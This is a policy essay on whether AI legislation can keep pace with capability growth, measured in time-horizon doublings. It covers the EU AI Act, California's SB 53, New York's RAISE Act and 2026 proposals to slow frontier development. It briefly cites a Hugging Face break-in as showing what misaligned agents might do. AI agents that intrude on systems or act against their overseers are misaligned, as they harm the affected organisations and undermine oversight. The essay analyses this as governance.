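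California has begun to repair its law. Under Executive Order N-9-26, the state's Government Operations Agency must recommend changes, including a new definition of the incidents that developers must report. The legislature would still have to pass the changes.

SB 53 also has a review clause, but it would not have helped here because it does not cover the definition of an incident. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The first recommendations are due 459 days after Newsom signed the law and a year after it took effect, enough time for more than three doublings at METR's latest rate. If a legislator introduced a bill in January 2027 and it moved as fast as SB 53 did, the new definitions would apply in January 2028.

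The duties in New York's RAISE Act begin later, on 1 January 2027. The new office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year, so the first report covering a full year could not appear before 2028. The amended law also lets the office write regulations. That could make New York quicker to adapt than California, where LawAI wants the emergency services office to have the power to add new kinds of reportable incident.

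### Do repair powers work faster than new laws?

Using a power in a law to amend it should be faster than passing a new law. The Commission could probably have changed the compute threshold in six to nine months, with a few months for drafting and consultation and three for objections.

The Commission left the threshold unchanged for more than two years. In the same period, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, and Parliament and the Council negotiated and passed it. So far, only guidelines, which are not binding, have clearly been faster than legislation.

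The Omnibus had a deadline with consequences, but nothing happens if the Commission decides that a new threshold is not yet "necessary". A date alone may not be enough, since the standards bodies missed two deadlines.

Legislators seem to have become less willing to leave the timing open. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that remove overlaps between the AI Act and other product safety laws, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. That gives the Commission 371 days, longer than the Omnibus took, so these acts too may be slower than an urgent amendment.

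Faster repair reduces democratic control. Emborg accepted in 2023 that broad delegation lets the Commission make decisions without the active approval of elected politicians, but thought it was an adequate safeguard that Parliament and the Council could object or take the power back. That view seems reasonable for a number such as the compute threshold but is harder to defend for a new prohibition, which is probably why legislators kept control of the list of prohibitions.

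Legislators could avoid the delay in updating the threshold by writing a rule that updates itself, such as the moving threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which follows the largest training run. But regulators would have to know the size of that run, and companies rarely publish such figures. Uuk reports that campaigners and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November, complaining that the Act's most demanding duties already depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' figures for computing power.

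## Does a high count show that legislatures are too slow?

The count measures how much the best available models changed while legislators made a law. A high count alone does not show that legislatures are too slow, because whether the change matters depends on what the law regulates, how the harm happens and how easily legislators can correct a mistake.

Many people in the field nevertheless draw the conclusion directly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

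1. The capability of the best models changes several times while legislators make one law.
2. The right rule depends on what the models can do.
3. So the law is wrong by the time it applies.
4. So legislators must work faster or regulate differently.

The counts support the first step, at least for software tasks. The other three need separate arguments.

### Which rules depend on capability?

Bennett Moses (2003) argues in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that people who complain that law fails to "keep up" with technology seldom define what keeping up would mean. Most new technology requires no change in the law. Killing someone is murder whatever the device, and the same rules of the road apply to the latest car as to the last one. An employer who uses an AI model to illegally reject women breaks the same law whether the model dates from 2021 or 2026.

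A later paper, *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), criticises the idea of a race itself. It argues that metaphors of law falling behind "reify both technology and law", meaning that they treat each as a thing at some measurable stage of progress. This is a fair criticism of any count of doublings per law, because a time horizon measures one kind of ability in AI agents and nobody has a matching scale for law. A count of 14 doublings therefore doesn't mean that the law is 14 steps behind.

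Bennett Moses still thinks the metaphor contains an insight, because new technology does often cause legal problems. The paper lists four kinds:

- a possible need for special laws, to ban, restrict or encourage something new
- uncertainty about how existing rules apply
- rules that cover too much or too little
- rules whose original justification has disappeared

The AI Act has had at least the first three of these problems, with intimate images, models under test and the compute threshold. The number of doublings doesn't predict any of them, because a single new ability can cause all four, while ten doublings of an ability that no rule depends on may cause none.

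Whether improvements in AI weaken a rule depends on the rule's justification. The 2003 paper uses an example from the philosopher Frederick Schauer, in which a restaurant bans dogs because they are likely to annoy customers. If someone bred a perfectly behaved dog, the ban would be as clear as before but would serve its purpose less well. As models improve, the AI Act's compute threshold can likewise serve its purpose less well, but the case for the Act's ban on fake intimate images doesn't weaken.

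Legislators can't always tell which of their rules rely on an assumption about technology. Under an old rule of English law, a landowner owned the space above the land "up to the heavens". The rule relied on an unstated assumption that people could not fly. In 1815 a court declined to treat a board overhanging a garden as a trespass, partly because balloonists would then have trespassed on every field they flew over. The AI Act's exemption for testing rested on a similar unstated assumption about models before their release. The second step of the argument therefore holds for some rules, and legislators will discover a few of those rules only when something goes wrong.

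### Available models and models in use

Releases and time horizons measure what is available, not what people use. Suppose an employer bought a screening tool in 2024 and keeps it for three years. At METR's recent rates, the time horizon of frontier models would double eight to ten times in that period, but the employer's tool would stay the same. For harms that come from wide use, such as biased hiring, the count overstates how far the law has fallen behind.

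The gap between release and wide use can also be short, as it was with ChatGPT. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) records a remark that waiting for wide use is dangerous because a market may by then have settled into an unsafe state that is harder to change. The paper gives the example of large language models, which it describes as hard to reconcile with the GDPR.

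A count of public releases is too low for harms that occur during development. A law on incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in has to deal with internal models that don't appear in any list of releases.

### Would faster laws stay up to date?

Even if a rule does depend on capability, speeding up the legislature solves only part of the problem. A parliament could pass a law in a day, apply it at once and then leave it unchanged for five years. At 110 days per doubling, the longest time horizon would double 16 or 17 times in those five years, about as many times as between the AI Act's proposal and the start of its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. How often legislators revise a law can therefore matter more than how quickly they pass it.

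Experts on European AI policy seem to hold a similar view, although most expect governments to fall behind. In mid-2024 Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey that explores disagreements among experts. They invited 203 people and heard from 29, of whom 22 answered the first round. In that round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation.

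That is 18 people. Only two of the 22 respondents worked in industry, and the answers were forecasts. The result is good evidence that the worry is common among people who work on AI policy, but it can't show that the worry is correct or that slow legislatures are the cause.

In the second round, 18 experts answered a question about what would keep EU regulation flexible enough for new developments. Of these, 84% rated sufficient resources for the authorities as important and 78% rated updating the rules through implementing and delegated acts as important, but only 61% did so for a technology-neutral definition of AI. Bennett Moses similarly argued in 2007 that careful drafting cannot protect a statute from later technology without agencies, courts and law reform bodies to adapt the law.

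### The value of waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that legislators should often wait when technology moves quickly and nobody yet knows where the problems will be. The idea comes from finance, where a *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's demand first. Similarly, a legislature that regulates today gives up the chance to do so next year with better information.

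An invented example shows when this works. A proposed rule has an even chance of being good or bad. A good rule is worth 10 a year to society, a bad one costs 8 a year, and everyone will know which it is after one year. Over five years, the expected values are:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pass the rule now and never repeal it | ½ × 50 − ½ × 40 = 5 |
| Wait a year, then pass it only if it is good | ½ × 40 = 20 |
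| Pass it now and repeal it after a year if it is bad | ½ × 50 − ½ × 8 = 21 |

The case for waiting depends on how hard it is to undo a bad law. Waiting is much better than passing a law that nobody can repeal, but slightly worse than passing one that legislators can and will repeal.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, think it is very hard to change a law once it has passed. Companies reorganise around it, some people come to benefit from it, and inertia keeps it in place. They cite a California rule on the flammability of furniture, which became the standard across the US and spread the use of flame retardants whose harm to health became clear only later. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to deepfakes, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that protect established companies.

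The recent AI laws in Colorado, New York and the EU have been less permanent than this suggests, since legislators replaced or postponed large parts of them within about two years. But some details have stayed in place, such as the EU's compute threshold.

Dickinson and Frazier's remedies would make repeal easier or delay a law's start. A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which brings the law close to the third row of the table. A *sunrise clause* delays a law until a condition is met, such as an agency having the staff to enforce it. The Commission's proposed trigger for the high-risk duties was a sunrise clause. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that US legislators will use such clauses well, because voters reward visible action.

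They would rather rely mostly on courts, which can apply old principles of negligence, defamation and product liability to new facts. Courts also can't refuse to decide a case because the technology is new. In 1955 an English court had to decide whether accepting a contract by telex was more like using the telephone or the post, and it chose the telephone. Bennett Moses thought this flexibility remarkable, but also called the common law slow and piecemeal. It depends on somebody who knows about the harm and can afford to sue, and a person refused a loan by a biased model may lack the knowledge or the money.

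### When waiting is expensive

The table leaves out the chance of a disaster during the year of waiting. Suppose that, without the rule, there is a chance *q* of a disaster that year that causes a loss of 300, and that even a bad version of the rule would prevent it. Waiting then has an expected value of 20 − 300*q*. If *q* is above 5%, the legislature does better to pass the rule now, even if it can never repeal it.

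Rinehart answers such worries by arguing that regulators already have many tools, including more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. For existential risks, Rinehart argues that detection matters more than prevention. Relying on detection works if the warning leaves time to act before the disaster. By contrast, *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that judging a company by its results doesn't work when one failure is irreversible.

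Detection may also require new law. Only the developers have much of the information a legislature would hope to gain by waiting, and a regulator without a right to it could wait a year and learn little. Rinehart's reasoning is therefore a better argument against early restrictions on AI than against early reporting duties, which are less burdensome and let legislatures learn more while they wait.

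The same reasoning applies to the technology, since society can wait before adopting something risky. Economists disagree about how long to wait. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which society adopts a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. In a 2025 model by Gans, a different economist from Gan, people learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption.

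### Delay that legislators choose

Part of a law's lead time is deliberate. Legislators originally planned a transition for the AI Act's stand-alone high-risk duties that was long enough for about six doublings, and they could have chosen a shorter one. A count that includes this time accurately measures how much the technology changed, but it is poor evidence that legislators are unable to act sooner.

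Negotiation also has a purpose. One expert in the Delphi study said that democratic decisions are slow because every group in society needs to be consulted. Another thought that people misunderstand regulation, and that it sets out values new technology has to meet, "not the other way around". On that view, the AI Act's rules on discrimination can be right even if every model on the market has changed since the Act was proposed. A third pointed out that the Act took years to draft and many people still thought it was rushed.

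A deliberate delay still leaves people unprotected. Legislators can judge it by what each month achieves. Giving companies time to test their systems may justify a delay of several doublings, but six months spent waiting for a governor's decision on a finished bill is harder to defend.

### Slowing the models instead

The count would halve if the doubling time were twice as long, just as it would if laws were made in half the time. Until 2026, calls to slow AI development came mostly from outside the industry. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that in July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

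After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down to give society enough time to "harden" against new capabilities (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). This reason for slowing down is close to the pacing problem.

The best-known proposal came in September from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. The plan has three steps:

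1. Developers give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make models safe. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Extra time for public deliberation is a secondary benefit.

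In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation that cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Amodei called a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

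Such a wait would change the count only modestly. Even if it added 90 days to every whole-number generation, the typical interval would rise from 383 to 473 days. A law with a lead time of 2,416 days, such as the AI Act's stand-alone duties, would then span about five generations instead of six. The doubling time would have to be 22 times as long as METR's latest estimate for only one doubling to fit into that lead time. For a law made as quickly as SB 53, it would have to be a little over three times as long.

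### Four options and a model of six rules

The AI Futures Project published its options in August 2026. It suggests starting with the simplest option and moving to more demanding ones, using the second or the third but not both.

| Option | Example | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving models | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could prepare training data in advance and resume quickly |
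| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes at lower capability levels, where it is worth less |
| Limit on the models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Maximum level of risk | A 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors have to estimate the risk, and companies will put pressure on them |

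The third option has an advantage for lawmakers. Under a nine-month rule, the public would probably get a model before its developer could use it for research, so regulators could study it first.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules, most of them versions of these four. In the model, a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay under a limit, and that no capability will be delayed by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead.

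Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how well safety research works, which nobody knows. In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety work. Reducing the risk by that factor means halving it about 5.8 times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if all computing power is devoted to safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends that to 30. Since 17.2 months is 57% of 30, the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

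Under one policy that comes fairly close to that limit, the developer first puts everything into safety research and then repeats the original development path. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. If all the spare capacity goes to safety, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These percentages are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, so they are useful mainly for comparing rules.

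The comparison also shows that the number of doublings is a poor target. In Gan's other paper, a developer moves computing power from serving customers to safety research and keeps capability research unchanged. Every new capability still arrives on its original date, so the count doesn't change, but the risk falls from 75% to 51%. Slowing down without doing more safety research can leave people exposed to a dangerous model for longer.

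### Objections to slowing down

An AI company can slow its own development but not that of its rivals. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a developer that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They add that investors have bet on speed, and cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in eleven months.

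Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to an article in Lawfare. The embedded evaluators are meant to make this verification possible. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of an investigation may deter even joint safety testing. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination would need government support because of this antitrust risk.

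Other countries might not slow down either. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. A year is roughly how long California took to make SB 53, and about a third of the time the EU took to adopt the AI Act.

It also matters who decides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on a plan from the company that was winning the race and about to sell its shares to the public. Similarly, 80% of the Delphi panel opposed continued reliance on self-regulation in EU policy.

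If governments are to decide instead, they may need legislation, which raises the same problem of delay. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could impose some form of pacing almost immediately, but accepts that some proposals might need approval from Congress, as might an agency with the power to compel audits. If Congress took as long as California did over SB 53, capability would double about three times before the slowdown began. Legislators would face that delay only once, however, because AI would advance more slowly while they made every later law.

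A pacing law could also go out of date. Its nine-month lag or 70% share would be a guess about what is safe at a given level of capability, much like the AI Act's compute threshold. The think tank IFP proposes a conditional version, in which developers would move resources away from automated AI research only if that research crossed thresholds for severe risk. This would avoid slowing AI before there is a clear reason, but somebody would still have to set the thresholds and keep them current.

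Some of these rules would give legislators less time to deal with harms from wide use. A pause that devotes all computing power to serving customers, or IFP's option of moving it towards new applications, slows the development of frontier models while spreading the use of existing ones. A legislature worried about autonomous hacking would gain time, but one worried about biased hiring might lose it because employers adopted the tools sooner.
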